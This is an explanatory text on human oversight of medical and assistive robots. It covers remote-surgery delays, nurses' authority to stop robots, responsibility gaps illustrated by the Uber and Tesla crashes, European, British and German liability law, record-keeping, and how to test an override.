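In September 2001 surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a woman in Strasbourg. Jacques Marescaux and his colleagues reported an average delay of 155 milliseconds between a hand movement and its appearance on the surgeon's screen. An instrument moving at 50 millimetres per second, the speed limit in the rabbit trial, travels nearly 8 millimetres in that time. At 5 millimetres per second it travels about 0.8 millimetres, so a remote surgeon can regain precision by working slowly.

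Some delay remains even when everyone is in the same building. Yee and colleagues measured a delay of 85 milliseconds before their robot arm began to respond to a command, after which it approached the commanded position gradually. If a supplier quotes only the network delay, the figure omits part of the delay the surgeon experiences.

Losing the connection to a surgical robot is more dangerous than having a slow one. In *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026), a veterinarian was operating on a live pig through a new console when the signal reporting the state of the patient-side robot stalled. The team had to restart the software, and the interruption took up 3.7 minutes of a 32.5-minute robotic session. At 15 breaths a minute, instruments left in place for that long would be exposed to the movement of about 55 breaths.

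A plan for a lost link could run as follows, with illustrative times:

1. After 0.3 seconds without a valid signal, the robot cuts the current, holds softly and sounds an alarm in both rooms.
2. The bedside surgeon says aloud that she has control, and the robot rejects remote commands.
3. If the link returns within 30 seconds, she may hand control back. The remote surgeon first checks a live picture, and the robot ignores where his hands moved in the meantime.
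4. Otherwise she continues from a local console, or withdraws the instruments and finishes by hand.

The plan needs a surgeon at the bedside who can complete the operation. Remote surgery can therefore bring a specialist's skill to a hospital that has a general surgeon, but it offers much less to a place without one. Remote scanning is easier to justify in such places. Wu and colleagues describe studies of abdominal ultrasound over a 5G link, with an assistant beside the patient. The remote scans produced comparable images but took longer. If the link fails during a scan, the assistant can lift the probe away.

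### Nurses who want to say "not yet"

In intensive care, a nurse is usually the person closest to the robot. For *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement* (2026), Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues asked 38 critical care nurses from two Istanbul hospitals what authority they would want. In seven online focus groups between April and June 2026, the nurses discussed five scenarios, including a robot that helps patients move and a persuasive but misleading AI recommendation.

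The nurses wanted clinicians to decide when to use, delay or stop a robot's help. One said, "I should be able to say, 'Do it' or 'Do not do it'." They would check an AI recommendation against the monitor and the patient before acting on it. Several said a robot must not give medication, enter a room without the nurse, or be trusted with critically ill children. They welcomed help with transport, paperwork, dose calculations and heavy physical work.

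About 92% of the nurses had never or rarely used AI for problems in intensive care, and their average age was 28. The study therefore records what nurses expect to want, and they may behave differently on a busy night with a robot that has worked well for a year. *Inpatient Nurses’ Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots* found a similar wish for human supervision, also among nurses imagining future robots.

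Their limits conflict with their hope that robots would free time for patients. A robot that may enter a room only with a nurse saves her no time there unless the job would otherwise need two people. In *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots*, Tamir (2025) recounts a study of a Japanese nursing home in which robots failed to save labour and carers spent time on the machines instead of the residents. The best early uses are probably deliveries outside the room and lifting inside it.

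Delaying a task is also a separate power from cancelling or stopping it, and the ward robot's priority table leaves it out. Suppose the robot arrives to help turn a patient whose blood pressure has just dropped. If the nurse cancels, she has to remember to ask again, and if she presses stop, the robot blocks the bed. A "not yet" command should make the robot wait outside, keep the request open and remind her after perhaps 15 minutes. The robot should never start by itself at that point, because the patient may still be unstable.

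Wu and colleagues offer a framework that suits these findings. They describe separately what the robot can sense, plan and do, what the AI can recommend, and how far the work can go without human input. A fourth part covers who sets goals, approves risky acts, overrides the system and remains accountable. This separation is useful in their example of automatic thyroid scanning, where safety staff supervise the robot and are ready to stop it, while clinicians interpret the images.

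The fourth part still combines powers that different people may hold. When a robot helps turn a patient, for example, a doctor may set the goal, a physiotherapist may approve the method, and the nurse and patient may each be able to stop the robot. A hospital should name who holds each power. The framework in *Virtual Reality–Enabled Physical AI Training for Supportive Nursing Robotics* permanently excludes medication, invasive procedures and independent clinical judgement from the robot's tasks, and would allow help with repositioning only after staged checks.

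### Colonoscopy, task by task

In a colonoscopy, a clinician examines the large bowel with a flexible camera and can also remove growths. Manfredi and colleagues reviewed 60 publications and proposed dividing control by task, because one procedure can combine several degrees of automation.

| Task | Machine's part | Clinician's part | If the machine fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the camera | Propels or steers it | Supervises and intervenes | Clinician takes over by hand |
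| Inspecting the bowel | Tracks how thoroughly the clinician has looked | Inspects | Clinician looks again |
| Finding growths | Highlights suspects | Confirms or dismisses them | Clinician relies on their own inspection |
| Classifying growths | Predicts the type | Decides | Clinician's own interpretation |
| Removing growths | Steadies the tool | Chooses and controls treatment | Clinician overrides at once and finishes conventionally |

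Control authority varies between systems, and so does the evidence for them. Randomised trials show that AI detection helps clinicians find more growths, though its effect on later cancers remains uncertain. Robotic propulsion is still being tested in laboratories and small early trials.

Dividing the work by task has a weakness because the tasks affect each other. A robot that moves the camera determines what the detection software can examine. If the robot withdraws the camera too quickly, the software will miss growths even though both are working as designed. The clinician who inspects the bowel should therefore also control the speed of withdrawal.

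Manual takeover also needs testing. Some experimental devices move forward by inflating balloons against the bowel wall. If the balloons stay inflated when the device fails, nobody can safely pull it out, so they must deflate on failure and leave the device free to slide. A patient who is awake should also be able to stop the procedure during any task by asking.

### When the user is the patient

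The user of an assistive robot is often the person it touches, and may have limited movement or speech. An emergency stop button is useless to someone who can't lift an arm to press it. The designer has to find a stop signal that each user can still give when tired, startled or in pain.

| | Feeding arm | Self-driving wheelchair | Walking exoskeleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commands | The user, after a carer loads the food | The user | The patient, within a therapist's plan |
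| How the user can stop it | Turning away, closing the mouth, a head switch | Releasing a joystick or chin control, or puffing into a tube | A hand switch, a spoken word |
| Who else can stop it | Anyone nearby | Anyone nearby, in immediate danger | The therapist |
| Safe state | Spoon clear of the mouth, arm easy to push away | Brakes on, after clearing any road | Upright in a harness, or seated |

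Suppose a head switch registers 95% of a user's attempts to stop a feeding arm, and a camera registers 90% of the times he turns away. If the failures are independent, both miss in 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of attempts, or one in 200. A muscle spasm could make both fail at once, so the true rate may be much higher.

A better design needs no stop signal during the risky part. The arm brings the spoon to within a few centimetres of the mouth and waits until the user leans forward to take the food. Someone who can't lean can give a deliberate signal for each spoonful, and a missed signal then delays the food by a few seconds. Wu and colleagues list muscle and brain signals among the ways of reading a person's intent. These signals suit stopping the arm better than starting it, and starting should require confirmation.

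The rule that many people may stop a robot and few may restart it works badly for robotic wheelchairs, because stopping one confines a person rather than delaying a delivery of supplies. If a carer can stop the chair from behind and the user needs the carer's permission to move again, the carer has power over the user's body. The user should be able to lift a carer's stop unless there is an immediate danger or someone has lawful authority to restrict him. A carer also should not redirect the chair while the user objects.

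Disagreements are easier to handle when the hospital separates stopping a movement from deciding on treatment. If a carer wants lunch finished, a clinician wants the patient to gain weight and the patient turns his head away, the feeding arm should withdraw, whether he is full, confused or angry. The people involved can discuss the reason afterwards, and the arm should stay back until he accepts food again. If he wants a food that a clinician considers a choking risk, the clinician can explain the danger and refuse to recommend it, but nobody should lock it out of the robot's menu without telling him.

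A patient with dementia may be unable to give informed consent, a problem Tamir raises for humanlike care robots. His refusal should still stop the robot's movement. His capacity to decide affects what happens next, including who may authorise another attempt and whether a person should help him instead. Tamir also warns that designers give such robots human features partly to win trust and compliance. If a patient refuses, the robot shouldn't use a sad face to change his mind.

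### Should the clinician always have the last word?

Many writers on medical AI assume that clinicians are the ones in control. In *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023) examined 42 publications and found that they named clinicians as being in control 25 times and patients five times.

A competent patient's refusal is the clearest exception. It binds both the surgeon and the robot, however good the surgeon's reasons. Patients can't refuse anything under anaesthetic, so they have to exercise their control beforehand. One of the publications that Hille and colleagues reviewed argues that patients may need to know about the surgeon's power to override the robot before they can weigh the risk. A consent form should state which steps the robot performs, who can take over and whether that person has done the operation by hand, so that the patient can accept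 the surgery but decline the automation.

A clinician's authority to override a robot is also of little use without the skill to take over. Manfredi and colleagues caution that human oversight isn't a sufficient safeguard by itself, because rescue depends on competence, awareness and recognising that the machine has failed. They also cite concerns that AI assistance erodes clinicians' own abilities. If a clinician supervises 100 procedures a year and has to take over in one of every 200, she will do so on average once every two years, probably on a difficult patient. Doing one procedure in ten by hand would give her practice on ten a year.

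But if the machine becomes better than she is, those ten patients get worse care so that others have someone competent to take over. Practicing on simulators and straightforward cases reduces this harm but doesn't eliminate it, and patients should know when their care serves as practice.

Human control isn't necessarily safer either. In the rabbit trial, an instrument straying more than 5 millimetres from its entry point was grounds for aborting. The error never exceeded 0.84 millimetres under the model's control, and Yee and colleagues found that every breach of the limit that day happened while a person was steering. The model was in control for only about a minute in total, so this is weak evidence that it was better. But like the driving data on takeovers, it supports keeping automatic limits on after a person takes over.

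Some emergencies happen too fast for human judgement. An instrument moving at 50 millimetres per second travels 5 centimetres in the one second a surgeon takes to react. In laser eye surgery, a tracker has to pause the laser when the eye darts away. In these cases the machine should stop itself, and no one should be able to order it to continue until the cause is clear.

The software's authority to enforce limits should cover only the robot's own movements. If a large vessel tears and a limit keeps the robot's arm out of the area where the surgeon needs a clamp, she must be able to have the arms detached and reach in herself. The bedside team must be able to detach them without power, a password or software permission, and the surgeon must know how to operate without the robot.

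## Assigning responsibility and meeting the law

Suppose the ward robot's arm bruises a patient's hand while setting down a dressing kit. The nurse made an ordinary request, no alert reached the remote operator, and the AI planner chose a movement that nobody had programmed. The patient wants to know who is to blame and who will pay. The hospital also needs to know who must prevent the next injury, and that may be someone else.

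### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that in some cases like this nobody is responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they could know what was going to happen and could have acted differently.
2. A learning machine acts on what it has learned, so its manufacturer and operator can't fully predict or control what it does.
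3. For some harms, therefore, no person has enough knowledge and control.
4. The machine itself can't bear moral responsibility.
5. So nobody is responsible for those harms.

Matthias called this a *responsibility gap*. A conveyor belt rarely leaves one, because someone either built it badly or used it badly.

His standard of knowledge may be too high. A dog's owner can't predict which child it will bite, but she knows that dogs bite, and people rightly blame her if she lets it loose in a playground. Similarly, a hospital can't predict which movement of the arm will go wrong, but it knows that learned models make mistakes, and it can find out beforehand how badly those mistakes could hurt someone.

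People also control the limits within which a robot moves. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* describes a policy from the debate on autonomous weapons called "boxed autonomy", in which a person confines the machine to operating limits. The ward robot's safety controller enforces such limits on speed and force. The planner may choose an unforeseeable path within them, but whoever set the force limit decided how hard the arm could press on a hand.

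Matthias's argument is harder to answer when several people each know a little. The model's developer may have known of a rare error, the manufacturer may have known how hard the arm can push, and the hospital may have known that patients rest their hands on the table. None of them knew enough to foresee the injury. But each could have asked the others, and an organisation chooses to stay ignorant if it buys parts from several suppliers without collecting what they know.

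Compensation closes only part of the responsibility gap. In 2021 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished blame for a harm from the duties to explain it, to answer for it publicly and to prevent it. An insurer could pay for a bruised hand without anyone learning why the robot's arm moved. Some injuries may be nobody's fault, but a hospital can still require a specific person to find the cause.

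### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that designers should prevent the gap. Their standard of meaningful human control has two conditions. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

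Suppose staff start resuscitating the patient in bed 12 while the robot is bringing a routine delivery. If the robot pushes through to the bedside, it obeys the nurse's order but ignores the reason she now has for keeping it out, so it fails the tracking condition. If it waits outside, but nobody at the hospital or the manufacturer understands when it will wait, it fails the tracing condition.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven pointed out, as Hille and colleagues recount, that putting a human in the loop isn't enough to ensure human control. An operator who approves 200 plans a shift without time to read them controls almost none of the robot's movements, even though the approvals help cause all of them.

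The standard has two weaknesses. First, writers often invoke it without explaining it. Of the 42 health publications that Hille and colleagues reviewed, 28 gave it only one or two paragraphs, and 124 of the 168 passages they analysed gave no purpose for it. A supplier's claim that its robot is "under meaningful human control" therefore means little until the supplier names the people involved and states what each can do. Second, tracing requires only one person, so a company could nominally meet the standard by sending one remote operator on a training course and recording her name. The earlier rule that responsibility shouldn't exceed authority, or authority exceed ability, rules this out.

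### When the nearest person takes the blame

While Matthias worried that people would find nobody to blame, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried that they would blame the wrong person. In 2019 she described the *moral crumple zone*, named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator may similarly absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system and its makers. Her cases include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

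The nearest operator is easy to blame because records usually include her last action but seldom the decisions that left her without a good option. An investigator who reads that the operator "failed to intervene" should check how much time she had. In the earlier takeover calculation, the operator needed five seconds to take control, but the arm reached the patient in 0.6 seconds.

### The Uber test car

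On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat alone behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

| Time before impact | Software | Operator |
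|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looks down for most of the next few seconds |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", ignoring her earlier path after each change | |
| 1.2 s | Recognises the danger, then holds back braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and starts to slow the car | |
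| 0.02 s | Disengages | Takes the steering wheel |
| After impact | | Brakes |

Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second pause because the system raised false alarms, and they relied on the operator to act during the pause. They had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while their own software controlled the car.

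A rough calculation shows what the pause cost. When the software recognised the danger, the car was doing about 19 metres per second and was some 22 metres from Herzberg. Had it braked at once at 7 metres per second squared, its speed on reaching her would have been

√(19² − 2 × 7 × 22) = √53 ≈ 7.3 m/s

That is about 16 mph (26 km/h), instead of the actual 39 mph (63 km/h). The figure leaves out the fraction of a second that brakes take to build up force. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any human driver to react.

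Vasquez was at fault too. The NTSB found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier, and its managers rarely reviewed the video that would have shown operators looking away. The NTSB also faulted Herzberg for crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona for insufficient oversight of testing.

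Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for charging Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

Several people knew enough and could have acted, so this was hardly a responsibility gap. Vasquez was not simply a scapegoat either. But Elish's warning fits what happened afterwards, when only Vasquez faced criminal charges, although others had decided that the car's main protection would be one person watching for hours.

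### The verdict against Tesla

In 2025 a Florida jury divided the blame for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. On 25 April 2019 George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 mph (100 km/h), with Autopilot on, while reaching for a phone he had dropped, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

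Jurors found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. They put the victims' losses at about $129 million, and Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Punitive damages of $200 million brought the total against Tesla to about $243 million.

McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and gave them too much confidence in it. The two accounts are compatible, since McGee could have lifted his foot or watched the road, and Tesla had years to restrict where the system would work.

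Tesla first asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict, as Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reported. She refused in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. On 9 July business groups asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict. They object to a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features" and to the size of the punitive award, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported that three state attorneys general also want the verdict reversed, or at least the punitive award cut to three times the compensatory damages. If that means only Tesla's $42.6 million share of those damages, the limit would be about $128 million. The Chamber lists the appeal as pending, so the verdict isn't yet a settled precedent.

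The objection about non-standard features matters for robots. If a manufacturer owes users only what its competitors already provide, a whole industry can leave out the same safeguard. But if a jury decides after the event that a new feature was required, designers have little warning of what the law requires.

An override is important evidence about who is responsible, but it doesn't settle the question. In a fatal crash in Texas, the NTSB found that the driver overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. This shows that the car followed the driver's command, but not whether the driver meant to press that pedal or whether the car should have accepted that command in front of a house.

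### What European law requires

Three sets of EU rules bear on the ward robot, and most of them were not yet in force in early December 2026.

| Rule | Applies from | Bearing on the ward robot |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 | A patient can claim for a defect without proving negligence |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Control system, supervision, records |
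| AI Act's oversight rules, for listed uses such as biometric identification | 2 December 2027 | Probably none |
| The same rules, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Direct, if the robot is a medical device and its AI counts as high-risk |
| AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 | Direct, if the robot is machinery and its AI counts as high-risk |

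**Human oversight.** The official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect faults
- remain aware that they may come to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
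- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it so that it reaches a safe state

These requirements are sensible for a designer, but they don't specify who on a ward may press the button. Knowing that she may over-rely on the robot also doesn't give an operator more time to react.

The rules were due to apply in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both dates and removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 14. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. A robot that only carries supplies is likely to fall under those requirements, while one that handles patients may be a medical device and stay under Article 14.

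The change could leave a gap in the duties of organisations that use high-risk AI. The Commission has to carry over the AI Act's design requirements and four other articles, on quality management, the provider's logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting, but it doesn't have to carry over Article 26. That article requires these organisations to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need. They must also keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, according to the text reproduced by SpringLex (2024). Without Article 26, a hospital with a supply robot would have to look to national workplace law or write these duties into its own policy.

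Whether the planner counts as high-risk is debatable. The 2026 regulation treats AI as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, but not if it is used solely for convenience or efficiency. A manufacturer could argue that the planner's failures endanger nobody because the safety controller catches them, but this holds only if the controller catches every dangerous failure. It can't detect, for example, that the robot has brought a patient another patient's medicine.

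The older Machinery Directive assumed that a driver or operator was responsible for a machine's movement, according to a document published by the Austrian Parliament. The new regulation adds the supervisor described earlier. It also requires that control systems keep machines with self-evolving behaviour within their defined task and movement space, and that people can correct these machines at all times.

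The consolidated text from the European Union (2026) adds rules for machines that drive themselves. A steering failure must not affect the safety of an autonomous mobile machine, and the machine must not endanger people on its way to a charging station. The instructions must describe its intended travel, working areas and danger zones. A hospital that chooses to send the robot somewhere outside that description will find it hard to blame the manufacturer.

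The new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presumes a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply. It can also presume a defect when one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by software updates under its control, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

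One provision directly counters the moral crumple zone by preventing someone else's contributing mistake from reducing the manufacturer's liability to the patient. If a defective robot arm bruises a patient's hand and a nurse was slow to press stop, the patient can still recover the full amount from the manufacturer. The patient's own carelessness, however, can reduce the claim. National law still governs the hospital's liability for poor training or maintenance.

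Laws on stopping AI are limited outside Europe too. Perez surveyed forty governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding stop requirements in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to resume.

### Britain and Germany divide the duties differently

Neither country's road law covers a hospital corridor, but both had to decide what a person owes when a machine is driving.

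| | Britain, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Germany, Road Traffic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the driving seat while the system drives | A "user-in-charge", immune from prosecution for how the car drives, until the time for answering a takeover demand runs out | Still the driver; may look away but must stay alert enough to take over without delay |
| Responsibility for how the system drives | An authorised company, usually the manufacturer or software developer | The manufacturer for the system's design; the vehicle's keeper for upkeep |
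| Vehicle with no driver | A licensed operator oversees the journey | The keeper must provide a technical supervisor, who can switch the driving system off and approve manoeuvres |
| Who pays an injured person first | The vehicle's insurer, which can then claim from the manufacturer | The keeper and the keeper's insurer |

If the system fails without asking for help, a British user-in-charge generally commits no driving offence by failing to notice. A German driver must take over if obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer drive safely, even when it has sent no request. The German rule may save lives when a tyre bursts, but it also gives prosecutors a reason to look first at the driver. The British rule puts more pressure on the company, which can change the software. The British government said in 2025 that it aimed to implement its Act in full in the second half of 2027.

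Germany's technical supervisor is a better model for the ward robot's remote operator. The law doesn't require the supervisor to watch a vehicle continuously. The duty to assess a manoeuvre begins when the vehicle signals for help and supplies enough data to judge it, and the duty to switch off begins when the vehicle signals that this is necessary. Someone else therefore has to be responsible for failures the vehicle doesn't detect. The keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor.

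### A working rule

The cases and the better parts of these laws point to the same rule: each duty should go to the party with the information, time and means to discharge it. A designer can apply it to one hazard at a time:

1. Find the last moment at which someone could still prevent the harm.
2. List the parties who could act by then.
3. Cross off anyone who lacks the information or the means.
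4. Give the duty to whoever can discharge it most reliably, and name them.
5. If nobody is left, go back to an earlier decision and repeat.

In the case of the bruised hand, the last chance to prevent the injury is in the 0.6 seconds before contact. The nurse and the remote operator can't react that quickly. The safety controller can, but it can't hold a duty, so the duty falls on the manufacturer, which chose the controller's sensors and the arm's speed and force limit. The manufacturer had months to make those choices and could test the arm. If its instructions ruled out using the arm at tables where patients rest their hands, the duty falls instead on the hospital manager who approved the task anyway.

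Going back in this way always leads to someone, because somebody decided to put the robot to work. If even that person can't judge whether the robot is safe, they shouldn't start it. The rule ensures that someone is responsible for every known hazard before the robot moves. It doesn't refute Matthias on blame, since a careful hospital may still cause an injury that nobody could have foreseen.

The rule has to count as "information" whatever a party could obtain with reasonable effort. Otherwise, a company could avoid a duty by never collecting it. Uber could have learned from its cabin videos that operators were looking away, and it had the means to restore the second crew member, so it had a duty to do so. Vasquez had a duty to keep her eyes on the road, and holding both responsible wouldn't excuse either of them.

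Anyone may stop the ward robot, but no one is obliged to unless the hospital also names the staff who must. Perez describes a man caught in an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee finally pressed it, and the man died ten days later.

### The ward robot's responsibility table

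| Duty | Who holds it | Information, time and means |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent contact that develops faster than a person can react | Manufacturer | Knows how the arm moves and stops; designs the safety controller before sale |
| Report the planner's known errors and test every update | Manufacturer, which must obtain the details from the model's developer | Can compare versions and withhold an update |
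| Decide which tasks, rooms and patients the robot suits | A named hospital manager | Knows the patients; can refuse before the robot starts |
| Check the stop buttons, scanner and safety settings | Hospital's technical staff | Can take the robot out of service for tests |
| Set the number of robots per operator, and the operators' hours | The company that employs the operators | Has the call records; can add staff or park robots |
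| Answer a robot's request, or reply "can't tell" | Remote operator | Has a live view, and the robot waits safely meanwhile |
| Check around the robot before restarting it after a person's stop | Bedside nurse | Stands next to it and controls the restart |
| Press stop on seeing a danger | Any member of staff beside the robot who has time to act | Can see the danger and reach the button |
| Tell patients what the robot does and how to stop it | Nurse responsible for the patient | Knows what the patient can understand and reach |
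| Preserve the records after an injury and explain it to the patient | The named hospital manager | Can lock the records and call in the suppliers |

Patients and visitors have no assigned duties. They may press stop, but a patient is not obliged to do so, even when the arm is pressing on her.

The hospital should attach the table to its contracts, and each duty holder should sign for their own rows. A supplier may try to shift a duty to someone else by contract, for example by making the remote operator "responsible for all robot movements". The hospital should ask the supplier to show that the operator has the information, time and means to carry out that duty, and strike out the clause if the supplier can't. The hospital should also name a deputy for every duty held by one person, so that someone covers it when that person is on leave.

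The table assigns responsibility for preventing harm, not for paying compensation. A patient with a bruised hand shouldn't have to work out which of the ten preventive measures failed before being compensated. The hospital could pay first and then recover the money from the manufacturer, much as British motor insurers can.

### What to log

Nobody can enforce these duties without records. Hille and colleagues cite the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body, whose recommendations on human control of automated weapons include audit trails and clearly identifiable operators. German law on driverless cars is more specific. The keeper must store data on, among other things, when the automation switches on and off, when the supervisor approves a manoeuvre, the software's status, network delay and any commands from outside. The ward robot needs similar records, in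 addition to the log of blended commands described earlier.

| Event | What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Sender, content, time, and whether the robot accepted it | Whose order the robot was following |
| Planner's proposal | Task, movement, model version, the authorising layer's decision | Whether the planner or the layer erred |
| Request for help | Picture and summary shown, time sent, time answered, the answer | What the operator knew and how long she had |
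| Change of control | Old holder, new holder, time of confirmation | Who could have acted |
| Limit or protective stop | Sensor readings, command before and after | Whether the safety controller worked |
| Emergency stop | Which button, when the signal arrived, when motion ended | Whether the stop path worked |
| Reset and restart | Who, where from, and when | Whether anyone checked the area |
| Change of software or settings | Old and new versions, who approved them | Whose decision changed the robot |
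| Workload | Robots per operator, calls waiting | Whether the employer gave her a workable job |

Suppliers are most likely to leave out the workload row. Without it, a late answer looks like the operator's fault even if nine other robots were calling her. All the machines' clocks should also be synchronised, because a half-second error could reverse the recorded order of a warning and a collision.

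The legal minimum periods for keeping logs are too short. The AI Act's minimum is six months. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers of some machines to make it possible to record data on safety decisions and keep it for a year, and to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. But under the Product Liability Directive, a patient generally has three years to bring a claim after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and the manufacturer's liability usually lasts ten years from when the product reached the market. A hospital that deleted all its logs after a year might therefore destroy the evidence that would clear its nurse.

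Storage costs don't justify deleting the robot's text records early. If the robot writes 20 kilobytes of commands and sensor summaries a second, ten years of continuous work produces about 6.3 terabytes. Video at 5 megabits a second would take up the same space in about four months, and it shows patients undressed, asleep or in distress. The hospital could keep the text records for ten years and save video only from 30 seconds before to 30 seconds after a stop, a collision or an override. How long it keeps each clip could depend on whether anyone was hurt.

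No single party should hold the only copy of the robot's records. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had told the victims' lawyers in the Benavides case that it couldn't find key data from the crash, and that an expert hired by the victims' side recovered the data from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding anything. The ward robot should send each record to the hospital's store and the manufacturer's at the same time, in a form that reveals later changes. The patient should be able to obtain the parts that concern them.

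Managers also need to limit how they use the records. If the number of stops a nurse has triggered appears in her annual review, she will hesitate the next time she suspects the arm is too close. The hospital should promise in writing not to discipline anyone for a stop made in good faith, and leave names out of the routine statistics on stops.

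## Testing whether an override works

An override has to work when the robot is fully loaded, the network is down and a tired nurse is reaching for the button. A hospital should test it under those conditions before any patient depends on it, and again after any relevant change.

### Five tests, in order

The tests begin in an empty room and end on a working ward, so nobody stands near the robot until testers have measured how it stops. If a test leads to a repair, the testers repeat every earlier test that the repair could affect.

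1. Check that every command source obeys its rank. The ward robot has seven sources and five kinds of command, which makes 35 combinations. Testers should try all 35, including the ones the robot must reject, because ordinary use rarely exercises those. They should also wait for each time limit to run out, to confirm that permissions lapse and restrictions stay.

2. Measure stopping time and distance at full load and full speed. ISO has a binding annex on this measurement in its 2025 standard for industrial robots. The measurement should run until the robot is completely still. *CALM* (2026), an experiment in which seated people pressed a button to halt an approaching robot, used the distance left after the full stop, not the distance at the press. The earlier separation calculation assumed that the robot stops in 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres. If a full load raises this to 0.6 seconds and 0.3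 metres (illustrative figures), the distance before allowances grows from 1.1 to 1.52 metres, and a scanner set for the lighter robot triggers 42 centimetres too late.

3. Cut communications, power and sensors one at a time, in every phase of a delivery, with a mannequin in the bed. Partial faults are often harder to detect than a clean break, so testers should also freeze a camera picture, shift a sensor's readings, falsify a timestamp and slow the computer down. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends scoring whether the system detects each fault, contains it and falls back appropriately.

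4. Issue conflicting commands. Four sources may redirect the ward robot, which makes six pairs, or 12 tests if each source goes first once. Testers then press stop while another source keeps sending "forward", replay an old command, and press stop while the safety filter is backing the arm away.

5. Run unannounced drills with the people who will do the job. Staff know that drills happen but not when. The robot reaches towards a mannequin's hand while an observer holds a separate stop button. The drills should include night shifts and agency nurses, and the remote operator should have her usual number of robots.

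Even pressing a stop button takes practice. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes a workshop in which a volunteer stopped a robot arm that had come close to a dancer's thigh. The volunteer reported thinking at the time that she hadn't pressed the button properly.

### Measuring the result

The table defines four measures, with illustrative results from 60 drills that contained a hazard and 30 that only looked alarming.

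| Measure | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Needed interventions that succeed | Hazards that someone ended safely, divided by all hazards | 51 of 60, or 85% |
| Time from hazard to safe state | From the start of the hazard, not from the alert | Median 4 s, slowest 11 s |
| Unnecessary interventions | Interventions in harmless scenes, divided by all harmless scenes | 6 of 30, or 20% |
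| Harm caused by intervening | Interventions that made matters worse, divided by all interventions | 2 of 60, or 3% |

Staff intervened in 54 of the 60 hazards, but three of those interventions came too late, so 51 (85%) succeeded. With so few drills, the true success rate could be from about 74% to 92%. As with takeovers, the slowest times matter more than the median.

Drills make the first measure possible because the testers know how many hazards they created. During ordinary operation, the log has no entry when someone should have intervened but didn't, so reviewers have to look for these cases in a random sample of recordings.

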